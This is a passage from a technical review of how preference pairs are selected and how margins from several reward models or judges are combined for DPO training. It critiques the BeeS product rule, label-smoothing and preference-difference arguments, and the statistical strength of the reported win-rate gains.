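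Wrong labels therefore restrain the margin, and filtering them out removes that restraint. Developers can restore it with label smoothing, which treats every label as having a small chance of being wrong. Xu and colleagues added 5% smoothing to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. On three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, this version had the highest average score of the methods they compared on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Their formulas describe one pair in isolation, and they had to fit a calibration constant to make the formulas match real training runs.

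### The preference-difference argument

Lin and colleagues start from the fact that most datasets have one label per pair. Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response, and let $\Delta$ be the reward model's margin. With many annotators, the loss would weight both possible outcomes:

$$-\big[p\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

With one label, it is just $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, as if $p$ were 1. Lin and colleagues calculate the mean squared error between these two losses and arrive at

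$$\text{MSE}=\big[\text{Var}(p)+(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\times\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The bracket gets smaller as preferences become stronger and more uniform, which is their case for choosing pairs with large and consistent margins.

They assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators correctly and that $p$ is at least 0.5 for every pair, so at least half of annotators would agree with each label. They also set $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, so the reward model being trained supplies both the true probabilities and the predictions.

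This last assumption is a problem because larger margins shrink the bracket but increase $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$, which the argument does not account for. Multiplying the two averages is also valid only if $(1-p)^2$ and $\Delta^2$ are uncorrelated, but both depend on $\Delta$. If half the margins in a dataset are 0.5 and half are 4, the formula gives an error of 0.58, while averaging the squared error directly over the pairs gives 0.02.

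Without the faulty step, each pair contributes $\big(\Delta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big)^2$ to the average:

| Margin | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 |
| 1.28 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.001 |

The error peaks at a margin of 1.28 and falls on both sides. A tie contributes no error, because both losses equal $\log 2$ whatever annotators think. The corrected formula favours a margin of 5 over a margin of 1, but it favours a tie just as much. It measures how closely two losses match, which is a poor guide to how much a model learns from a pair.

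### What happened when Lin and colleagues filtered by preference difference

The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on most of the HH dataset and computed each pair's preference difference, the absolute value of its margin. They kept the top 40% to 90% of pairs by this measure, trained a new reward model on them, and used it to train a chat model with reinforcement learning. They also ran a version with DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses.

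| Model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% kept) | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% kept) | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% kept) | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90% kept) | 73.6% (60% kept) |

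The filtered win rates are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from several subset sizes. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives an upper limit on this inflation. For six equally noisy scores whose errors are not negatively correlated, the limit is about two standard errors on average, or roughly 4 points with 512 test prompts. The gains over the full dataset are 5 to 11 points, so the choice of subset size probably does not explain them all. In the reinforcement learning runs, filtered subsets also almost always beat random subsets of the same size.

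When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest differences, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, GPT-4's 12 verdicts were unanimous for fewer than 40% of pairs, and its agreement with the dataset's labels was below 50%. In the fifth with the largest differences, its verdicts were unanimous for more than half the pairs, and agreement was 83%.

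Another result from Lin and colleagues looks like parameter inflation. Stricter filtering raised the reward models' predicted accuracy on test pairs (the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$) but barely changed their actual accuracy. They count this as better calibration, but it is better only if the model trained on all pairs was underconfident.

Because preference difference is an absolute value, this filter keeps a pair even when the reward model strongly disagrees with its label. The gains therefore cannot come from removing such pairs, which is much of what a filter on signed margins does. They suggest that pairs with a large preference difference are useful even when some of their labels are wrong.

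### Diversity and shared errors

Neither derivation has a term for how much the pairs differ from one another, so a thousand near-copies of one easy question would satisfy both. Win rates in Lin and colleagues' experiments generally fell when they kept less than about 60% of the data, which they attribute to the model learning an oversimplified preference.

Fisher information measures how much a comparison helps in estimating the weights. In the linear Bradley-Terry model, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.0066 for a margin of 5. For feature differences of the same length, a tie therefore gives about as much information as 38 pairs with a margin of 5. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) accordingly recommends varied comparisons whose probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1. The calculation leaves out errors like $\zeta$, so it overstates the value of near-ties in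 a noisy dataset.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a linear classifier and finds that the best way to filter data depends on the amount of data and the accuracy of the filter. When examples are scarce relative to the number of features, it is best to keep some fraction of the easiest ones, those with large margins. If the filter measures quality with noticeable error, it is better to keep everything. When examples are abundant and the filter is accurate, it is best to keep only a small number of the hardest. That last result assumes clean labels and a squared-error loss, neither of which applies to DPO, but it does show that keeping large-margin examples is not always best.

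Requiring a large margin can also change which kinds of responses the pairs contain. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap between two responses' ratings from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The larger gaps came almost entirely from worse rejected responses, whose average rating fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. A model trained on such pairs may mostly learn to avoid answers that it would rarely have given.

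Deng and colleagues' argument also leaves out shared errors, a more serious omission for anyone who combines several sources. They use the argument to motivate BeeS, a selection method that merges several margins into one probability. But it treats noise as random error that weakens the signal, whereas a bias shared by every source changes the signal itself. The simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a biased scorer of this kind, whose weights are the true ones plus a fixed error. A model trained on its labels learns the biased weights more precisely as the data grow.

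Selecting large margins does not help with a bias that the reward models share. Suppose several reward models all score a response by adding its quality to its length, and that quality and length vary independently and by the same amount. Among pairs with a margin of 4, the chosen response leads by an average of 2 on quality and 2 on length. Every reward model scores the chosen response higher, so the pair passes even a strict filter, and the model trained on these pairs learns to give length as much weight as quality.

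## Rules for combining several margins into one score

A developer with margins from several sources needs a rule to combine them into one score for ranking the pairs. Any sensible rule ranks a pair near the top if every source gives it a large positive margin, and near the bottom if every source gives it a negative margin, which contradicts the label. The rules differ on pairs like the one about refreezing chicken, where one source gives a large positive margin and another gives a small or negative one.

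### The BeeS procedure

BeeS, the method of Deng and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Draw 2,000 pairs at random from the dataset and train a small language model on them with DPO.
2. For every pair in the dataset, compute an external margin with a separate reward model and an implicit margin with the small model before and after its training.
3. Clip each margin $m_i$ to the range from $L$ to $U$, so that anything below $L$ counts as $L$ and anything above $U$ counts as $U$. Then map it linearly to a number between 0 and 1:
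$$p_i=\frac{\text{clip}(m_i,L,U)-L}{U-L}.$$
4. Treat $p_i$ as source $i$'s probability that the label is right, and combine the $K$ sources by the product rule:
$$P=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^K p_i}{\prod_{i=1}^K p_i+\prod_{i=1}^K (1-p_i)}.$$
5. Rank the pairs by $P$ and keep as many from the top as the training budget allows.

The lower bound $L$ is −2 for both kinds of margin. The upper bound $U$ depends on the data and lies where large margins become rare, meaning that either fewer than 30 pairs have margins of $U$ or more, or the number of such pairs is smaller than the distance from $U$ to the largest margin. For example, if the largest margin is 60, $U$ can be 20 as long as fewer than 40 pairs have margins of 20 or more. Without an upper bound, a single outlier of 200 would give a clearly positive margin of 10 a probability of only 0.06.

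The procedure also works for iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses in every round. The developer trains the small model only in the first round, then scores and ranks the new pairs in each round.

### Deriving the product rule

Let $A$ be the event that the label is right and $\bar A$ the event that it is wrong. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, is

$$\frac{P(A\mid m_1,\dots,m_K)}{P(\bar A\mid m_1,\dots,m_K)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\bar A)}\times\frac{P(m_1,\dots,m_K\mid A)}{P(m_1,\dots,m_K\mid \bar A)}.$$

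The derivation needs two assumptions. Conditional independence means that the sources' margins are independent of one another among correctly labelled pairs, and also among mislabelled pairs. The last fraction then splits into a product of $K$ ratios, one for each source. By the theorem applied to each source separately, source $i$'s ratio equals $p_i/(1-p_i)$ divided by the prior odds, $P(A)/P(\bar A)$.

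The other assumption is an even prior: before anyone looks at the margins, the label is as likely to be wrong as right. The prior odds are then 1 and drop out, which leaves

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\prod_{i=1}^K\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Solving for $P$ gives the formula in step 4. Taking logarithms shows that the rule adds the sources' log-odds. A source at 0.5 adds nothing, one above 0.5 raises the score, and one below lowers it.

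An even prior is wrong for real datasets, where most labels are right. If five labels in six are right, the prior odds are 5, and the correct odds for two sources are the product of their odds divided by 5. Two sources at 0.7 then give 0.52, whereas the product rule gives 0.845. The probability falls because 0.7 is lower than the 83% the label started with, so each source is evidence against the label. The correction is the same for every pair and doesn't change the ranking, so it matters only to a developer who keeps every pair above a fixed probability, such as 0.9.

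### Three pairs under six rules

Suppose that $L=-2$ and $U=8$, and that two sources give three pairs the margins (5, 5), (7.5, 1) and (8, −1). The linear map turns these into probabilities of (0.7, 0.7), (0.95, 0.3) and (1, 0.1). Besides the product rule, a developer could use any of the following:

- The minimum rule takes the lowest probability.
- The mean takes the average probability.
- The penalised mean subtracts a penalty for spread from the average. Here the penalty is half the variance.
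- Majority vote counts how many sources have a positive margin and ignores its size.
- The log-sigmoid rule adds $\log\sigma(m_i)$ over the sources and works on the margins directly.

| Rule | (5, 5) | (7.5, 1) | (8, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.845 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| Penalised mean | 0.7 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| Majority vote | 2–0 | 2–0 | 1–1 |
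| Log-sigmoid | −0.013 | −0.314 | −1.314 |

The product rule ranks the pairs in the opposite order to the minimum rule. In log-odds, the second pair gets 2.94 from one source and −0.85 from the other, for a total of 2.10, which is higher than the first pair's 1.69. The third pair gets a probability of 1 from one source, which is infinite in log-odds, so it receives the highest possible score even though the other source contradicts its label.

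The linear map causes this reversal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin is a log-odds, so converting margins to probabilities with the sigmoid and then applying the product rule amounts to adding the margins. The totals would be 10, 8.5 and 7, and the balanced pair would come first. The linear map instead turns an increase in margin from 7.5 to 8 into a jump from 19:1 odds to certainty.

With only two sources, some of the other rules also coincide. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, instead of half the variance, gives the same score as taking the minimum.

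### Is the product rule strict?

Deng and colleagues call their aggregation "strict" and say that it lowers a pair's priority if any one source gives it a low margin. The third pair is a counterexample, but that example used $U=8$, which is close to ordinary margins. BeeS sets $U$ so high that few pairs reach it. With $U=30$, the three pairs score 0.073, 0.042 and 0.014, the same order as under the minimum rule.

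The log-odds of a mapped margin are $\log\frac{m+2}{U-m}$. When $U$ is far above both margins, the denominator hardly varies, so the ranking depends mainly on the product $(m_1+2)(m_2+2)$, which drops quickly as either margin approaches −2. If two pairs have the same total margin, the pair whose margins are closer together ranks higher when all the margins lie below the midpoint between $L=-2$ and $U$, and lower when they all lie above it. The midpoint is 3 when $U=8$ and 14 when $U=30$.

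A rough calculation suggests that lopsided pairs would rarely get through. Suppose two unrelated sources score the 61,135 pairs of UltraFeedback, and each source's margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5. About 30 pairs then exceed 19.5, so $U$ is about 19.5. To reach the top 10%, a pair with a margin of zero from one source needs a margin of about 16 from the other, which only one pair in 270 has. Fewer than 1% of the selected pairs would have a negative margin from either source. "Strict" therefore fairly describes nearly all pairs, though not the handful with a margin near $U$. Real margins may have longer tails, and a dataset with fewer pairs would have a lower $U$.

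At the other end of the scale, the rule can be too strict. Any margin of −2 or less becomes a probability of 0, so the combined score is also 0. (If the other source's margin has reached $U$, the formula gives 0/0, and the developer has to choose a value.) A score of 0 is reasonable for an external margin of −2, since under the Bradley-Terry model the label then has a 12% chance of matching a given annotator's choice. For an implicit margin of −2 with $\beta=0.1$, the chance is 45%, so the same bound gives the pair a score of 0 on very weak evidence.

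Deng and colleagues also say that the selection should exclude samples with negative margins. If one negative margin is enough to exclude a pair, BeeS becomes a consensus filter that uses the product rule only to rank the remaining pairs. The pair with margins of 8 and −1 is then excluded whatever its score. If a pair is excluded only when all its margins are negative, the exclusion adds little, because such pairs rank near the bottom anyway.

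### Conservative rules from reward-model ensembles

The minimum rule and the penalised mean have been used for longer in reinforcement learning, where they address a different problem, called overoptimisation. A chat model trained to maximise a reward model's score tends to start producing responses that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

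$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

The mean offers little protection if one of the five reward models greatly overrates a response. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one model does not overrate it. The penalised mean gives lower scores to responses on which the models disagree, and the developer has to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$.

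These experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, and some runs flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. When selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, these two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

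*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a more cautious conclusion. The study used human labels and varied the random seeds of both pretraining and fine-tuning. Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they shared one. Taking the minimum of the members' scores did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. No ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. For example, chat models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats because every reward model scored those formats highly.

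Eisenstein and colleagues also identified a problem with taking the minimum of raw rewards. Each reward model can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt, so the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. They fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two rewards towards zero. A filter that uses margins does not need this fix, because the constant cancels. It still needs the margins to be on a common scale, or the source with the narrowest range will supply the minimum for almost every clear pair.

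Some later work has tried to reduce the memory and computing time that ensembles require. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks to estimate uncertainty from one reward model instead of several. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design that saves resources by putting several output layers on one shared network, and cites evidence that ensembles of small add-on modules protect better against overoptimisation. Other work aims to improve the scores. Averaging the weights of several reward models makes the scores more reliable on unfamiliar data. Networks that send each input to a few specialised parts have more capacity to model preferences, but they generally need more computing resources. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies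 the minimum rule to DPO by subtracting a prompt-specific offset from each policy's implicit reward and taking the lowest result across an ensemble of policies.

These results support conservative filtering only indirectly. A chat model in training can keep generating responses until it finds one that a reward model overrates, whereas a filter selects from a fixed set of pairs. Keeping the top tenth of a dataset does favour pairs with overestimated margins, but much less than picking the best of 12,500 responses does. Filtering therefore needs less protection against overestimates, and a conservative rule still discards good pairs that one source underrates.

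### One question or several

The log-sigmoid rule comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted a chat model to be good in several respects at once, such as helpful and harmless. For each property $i$, they call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response. If the judgements on different properties are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that the response is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is

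$$\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y_i^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

A filter can use the rejected response as the reference, which turns each difference into a margin.

Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties with one that has 0.45 on the first property and 0.99 on the second. Adding log-odds gives a tie, because $9\times9=81$ and $\frac{0.45}{0.55}\times99=81$. The product rule would score both responses at 0.988. The log-sigmoid rule ranks the first response higher, with a probability of 0.81 against 0.45 for the second.

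The product rule treats every source as evidence about whether the label is right, so a high probability from one source can make up for a low one from another. The log-sigmoid rule treats the sources as separate requirements, so excellent harmlessness does not make up for poor helpfulness. The formulas differ only in that the product rule divides by $\prod p_i+\prod(1-p_i)$. A developer with two general-quality reward models has reason to use the product rule, provided that the probabilities are sound, while a developer with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness has reason to use the log-sigmoid rule.

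Because $\log\sigma(m)$ levels off near zero for large margins, raising a margin from 5 to 8 adds less than 0.01 to the score. The weakest source therefore largely determines the ranking among clear pairs, much as under the minimum rule. Wang and colleagues found that chat models trained on the sum of transformed rewards were both more helpful and more harmless than those trained on the sum of raw rewards, at every strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. They tested the rule as a training objective, so its value for choosing pairs is an extrapolation.

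Majority vote avoids the problem of scale altogether. Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *BalancedDPO*, apply it to image generators. Each scorer votes for one of two images, and the majority decides which image counts as chosen:

$$s=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K s_k\Big),\qquad s_k=\pm1.$$

This relabels pairs instead of dropping them. A tie makes $s$ zero, so the pair has no effect on training. For image models, Tamboli and colleagues report win rates 14.5 to 20.2 percentage points above those of ordinary DPO on three measures, but the scorers used for these measures had also voted on the training labels. When applied to text, voting cannot distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference unless there are many voters.

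### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a developer enters the same source twice by mistake, and it gives a pair a probability of 0.7. The right answer is still 0.7, since the second copy adds no information. The product rule gives 0.845 for two copies, 0.927 for three, and more than 0.999 for ten.

In a ranking, duplicate margins give extra weight to the signal they share. If a developer combines one external margin with implicit margins from two sizes of the same model, which correlate strongly, the implicit reward gets nearly two-thirds of the weight. BeeS allows several small models in step 1, so this could easily happen, although Deng and colleagues describe only one such model in their main set-up.

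Recent work on language models as judges suggests that even sources from different companies share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

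$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which comes to 2.0 for this panel. The majority was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates.

Unanimity was also less reliable than it seems. In another of Kohli's tests, nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings.

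Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made by giving five open-weight models two prompts each. Together, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but independent judges do not help much if they are often wrong. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three strong models alone were right on 93.3%.

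Neither study tested implicit rewards, and the weak correlation between implicit and external margins suggests that BeeS has less of this problem. But two accurate sources should correlate somewhat, because both usually pick the better response. Suppose five in six labels are right, and two sources each pick the better response 90% of the time with independent errors. The correlation between one source agreeing with the label and the other agreeing with it is then 0.50. If each source is 75% accurate instead, the correlation is 0.16. A correlation close to zero suggests that at least one source is not very accurate on this data, or that almost all the labels are right.

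### Estimating how reliable each source is

The product rule treats every $p_i$ as accurate. An alternative is to estimate from the data how reliable each source is. The classic method, published by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene in 1979, was designed for human observers. It starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to observers with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

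This requires no trusted labels, but it needs enough sources. Two sources that each vote for one of two responses produce four possible combinations, which give three independent frequencies. The model has five unknowns: how often the first response is better, and two error rates for each source. When the two sources disagree, the data can't show which is wrong. Counting the dataset's own label as a third vote gives seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

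Dawid and Skene's method also assumes conditional independence, so it can go wrong when judges make the same errors. Such judges can dominate the method's first guess at the answers, and the method then rates them as reliable because they agree with that guess. In Kohli's tests, the method matched majority vote on RewardBench at 92.7%, scored 0.8 points higher than it on one reasoning task and scored 1.3 points lower on another. Weighting judges by accuracy barely helped either, even though their accuracy was measured against the correct answers. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on another task.

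Newer methods try to model the dependence between judges directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model from the physics of magnets to represent how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote alike. The paper argues that sorting judges into separate groups is not enough, because their shared errors come from overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Modeling every pair requires estimating many quantities, since even ten judges form 45 pairs.

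Hossain and colleagues tested two simpler corrections for ranking UltraFeedback pairs by how trustworthy the majority's verdict seemed. The first discounts agreement between judges whose errors correlate. The second counts only support from judges outside a group known to share a weakness, here a bias towards a response's position in the prompt. They reversed some reference labels and checked how often the majority was right on the pairs that each method kept. Neither correction beat plain agreement when the reversals followed simple style features such as length. When the reversals were applied to pairs that the position-biased judges already got wrong, the second correction gained 2 to 5 points, while the first lost 3 points at the highest rate of reversal.

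In that last case, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent as its verdicts became less reliable. A developer therefore cannot choose a correction from correlations alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the rule on about 100 pairs with trusted labels. On each of eight fact-checking datasets, this procedure selected plain majority.

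### What calibration would need

The product rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 70% of labels should be right among pairs with $p_i=0.7$. The linear map's outputs are not calibrated. A margin of zero means that a source scores both responses equally, so it should leave the odds roughly unchanged. But the map converts it to a probability of 0.2 when $U=8$ and 0.06 when $U=30$, which is strong evidence against the label under the product rule. The probabilities also depend on a few extreme pairs that determine $U$, so removing 30 outliers from the dataset would change the probability of every other pair.

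Deng and colleagues present the map as an approximation, explaining that datasets usually lack well-defined preference labels. They name isotonic regression and histograms as the usual tools for a proper estimate. For a histogram, a developer would draw a random sample of pairs from the dataset and ask several careful annotators which response is better, without showing them the original label. The developer would then group the pairs by margin and count how often the original label was right in each group. Isotonic regression uses the same judgements without fixed groups, fitting the closest curve that never falls as the margin rises. The dataset's own labels cannot replace the new judgements, because the probabilities measure how likely those labels are to be right.

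Probabilities are hardest to calibrate at the extremes. A group of 100 pairs in which 80% of labels are right gives an estimate accurate to about 4 percentage points either way. Even if all 100 labels in the top group are right, the true error rate could still be 3%, so a sample of this size can't justify the probability of 1 that the linear map assigns at $U$. If probabilities were capped at 0.97, the pair in the earlier example with margins of 8 and −1 would fall from 1 to 0.78, below the other two. The pair with margins of 7.5 and 1 would still beat the balanced one, so a cap fixes only the most extreme case.

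Calibrating each source separately would not stop the product rule from counting shared evidence twice. A developer with trusted labels can avoid this by fitting one logistic regression to all the margins together:

$$P(\text{label is right})=\sigma(a+b_1m_1+\dots+b_Km_K).$$

If two sources are copies, their weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ add up to the weight that one would have had, and the answer stays at 0.7. An unreliable source gets a weight near zero. The regression also removes the need for $L$, $U$ and a common scale. It still assumes that each extra unit of margin adds the same amount of evidence. A developer would also need to refit it for every new kind of data, because a source's reliability can vary a great deal, as Skywork's did between TL;DR and HH.

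## Training experiments with Bayesian aggregation

BeeS could rank pairs well enough to pick good training data even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Deng and colleagues tested BeeS against other selection methods by having each method pick the same number of pairs from the same dataset. They trained the same starting model on each selection with DPO, and a GPT-4 judge compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. Apart from chance, any difference in results between two methods therefore comes from the pairs they picked.

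### Two thousand pairs and a small model

The smallest experiments trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs, after ordinary fine-tuning to make it follow instructions. Each model made two passes over the pairs in batches of 32, for a total of 125 updates. For TL;DR and HH, the judge compared answers to 400 test prompts with the dataset's own chosen responses. For UltraFeedback, it used the older AlpacaEval, which has weaker reference answers, so the win rates in that column are high.

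| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.00% | 70.25% | 61.49% |
| 2,000 at random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| 2,000 with the largest external margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| 2,000 with the largest implicit margins | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 90.68% |
| Full set | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

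The HH result for BeeS comes from the published version of the paper. The first version, which calls the method DM-MUL, gives 87.25%.

BeeS beats random selection on all three datasets, by about 37, 6 and 8 points. It beats both single margins only on TL;DR, where it leads the external margin by 17 points, more than five times the standard error. On HH and UltraFeedback it trails the better single margin by 2.0 and 0.5 points, gaps that chance could easily explain.

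The full set is a poor baseline on TL;DR. Training on all 92,858 pairs took about 5,800 updates and raised the model's score by less than 3 points, while training on 2,000 random pairs raised it by 12.5. A random subset has the same share of bad labels as the full set, so the long training run must have caused some of the shortfall. Any small subset would therefore have produced about 10 points of BeeS's 46.5-point lead over the full set. But on HH, the full set beat random pairs by nearly 8 points.

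These win rates are not corrected for length. The TL;DR judge was told to favour concise summaries, but a judge can still prefer longer ones, and the implicit margin depends on length. The HH judge had to pick the response that was "more helpful or harmless", with no guidance for cases where the two conflict.

Deng and colleagues also trained models on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative margins, where a source contradicts the label most strongly. On TL;DR and UltraFeedback, these models performed well below the starting model, whichever source supplied the margins. Training on the pairs selected by Skywork's margins lowered the UltraFeedback win rate from 61.49% to 25.84%. This is evidence that most of the strongly contradicted labels were wrong by the judge's standard, which a contradiction rate alone cannot show. On HH, training on the pairs selected by the implicit margin lowered the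 win rate from 70.25% to 32.00%, but training on those selected by Skywork left it at 69.75%. That is roughly the result we would expect if Skywork and the labels were each right about half the time on the pairs Skywork selected.

The training loss fell about as fast on the pairs with the lowest margins as on those with the highest, and more slowly on pairs with margins near zero. A developer who watches the loss could therefore mistake a set of reversed labels for an easy, clean dataset.

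Selecting pairs by perplexity, which measures how hard a response is for the model to predict, gave the most erratic results. Training on the 2,000 pairs with the largest perplexity gaps in favour of the chosen response gave a win rate of 1.75% on TL;DR. Training on pairs with gaps near zero gave 90.00% on HH, about the same as BeeS.

### A tenth of UltraFeedback

The larger experiments used 6,000 pairs and started from one of two Llama 3 8B models: the base model after ordinary fine-tuning, or the instruct model, which Meta had already trained for chat. Deng and colleagues used UltraFeedback and Llama-UltraFeedback, a variant with responses sampled from the instruct model. The table gives length-controlled and then raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent. The BeeS column comes from the first version of the paper.

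| Dataset and model | Before DPO | Random | External margin | Implicit margin | BeeS | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, base | 9.61 / 6.69 | 12.33 / 10.96 | 16.61 / 14.81 | 19.33 / 17.80 | 19.53 / 19.09 | 17.32 / 15.30 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 22.92 / 22.57 | 22.74 / 24.59 | 26.28 / 25.24 | 29.71 / 29.44 | 28.30 / 28.39 | 28.64 / 26.54 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, base | 9.61 / 6.69 | 11.58 / 9.51 | 21.11 / 18.63 | 18.88 / 16.25 | 21.67 / 20.01 | 19.92 / 16.45 |
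| Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct | 22.92 / 22.57 | 31.51 / 31.92 | 35.10 / 34.80 | 33.71 / 32.92 | 36.36 / 36.47 | 32.31 / 32.44 |

In the published version, BeeS has a higher length-controlled win rate for the instruct model on UltraFeedback, about 30%. In the first version, BeeS was 0.3 points below the full set in this setting and 1.4 points below the implicit margin. The published result is about 1.7 points higher, and with it BeeS beats the full set by about 1.4 to 4 points across the four settings and the better single margin by about 0.2 to 1.3. The change between versions is thus larger than any of BeeS's leads over the better single margin. A new training run or a change in the procedure could have caused it.

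The paper's abstract claims improvements of 3% to 8% from training on a tenth of UltraFeedback. The 8% figure comes from a Mistral model. Only one of the four length-controlled gains over training on the full set reaches 3 points. The raw gains fit the claim better, at 3.6 to 4.0 points in the three settings that did not change between versions.

### How much of this could be chance

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of roughly

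$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 805 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points for a win rate of 20% and 1.7 points for one of 35%. AlpacaEval's software gives nearly identical values. For example, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports the software's standard error as 1.32 points for a DPO-trained Llama 3 base model with a raw win rate of 16.77%, which matches the formula. The formula is only a guide for length-controlled win rates, because they are not simple proportions.

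If two models' errors were independent, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of 2.0 to 2.4 points. But both models answer the same questions, so some of the error cancels. If their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, the standard error falls to between 1.4 and 1.7 points. A gain then needs to be about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance.

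All four gains over random selection pass this test, even with the first version's figures (4.9 to 10.1 points). Of the gains over the full set, only the largest passes on its own. The published gains are all in the same direction, which adds some support, but less than four independent tests would, because the settings share questions and each selected subset is used for two models. The gains over the better single margin average about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Detecting a true gain of that size would take around 20,000 questions.

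This comparison is slightly unfair to BeeS, because the better of two noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. Under the same assumptions, that inflation is up to 0.6 points. Even twice the average lead would be well below 3 points.

These standard errors also leave out differences between training runs. A new run could use the pairs in a different order, and a new implicit source could be trained on a different random sample of 2,000. Deng and colleagues neither repeated their runs nor reported error bars, explaining that experiments with language models are "typically costly and relatively robust". Yet by their timings, a run on 6,000 pairs takes under an hour on four A100 processors. Five runs each for BeeS and the two single margins would take about 13 hours, not much longer than a single run on the full set.

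### A higher peak or protection from a bad source

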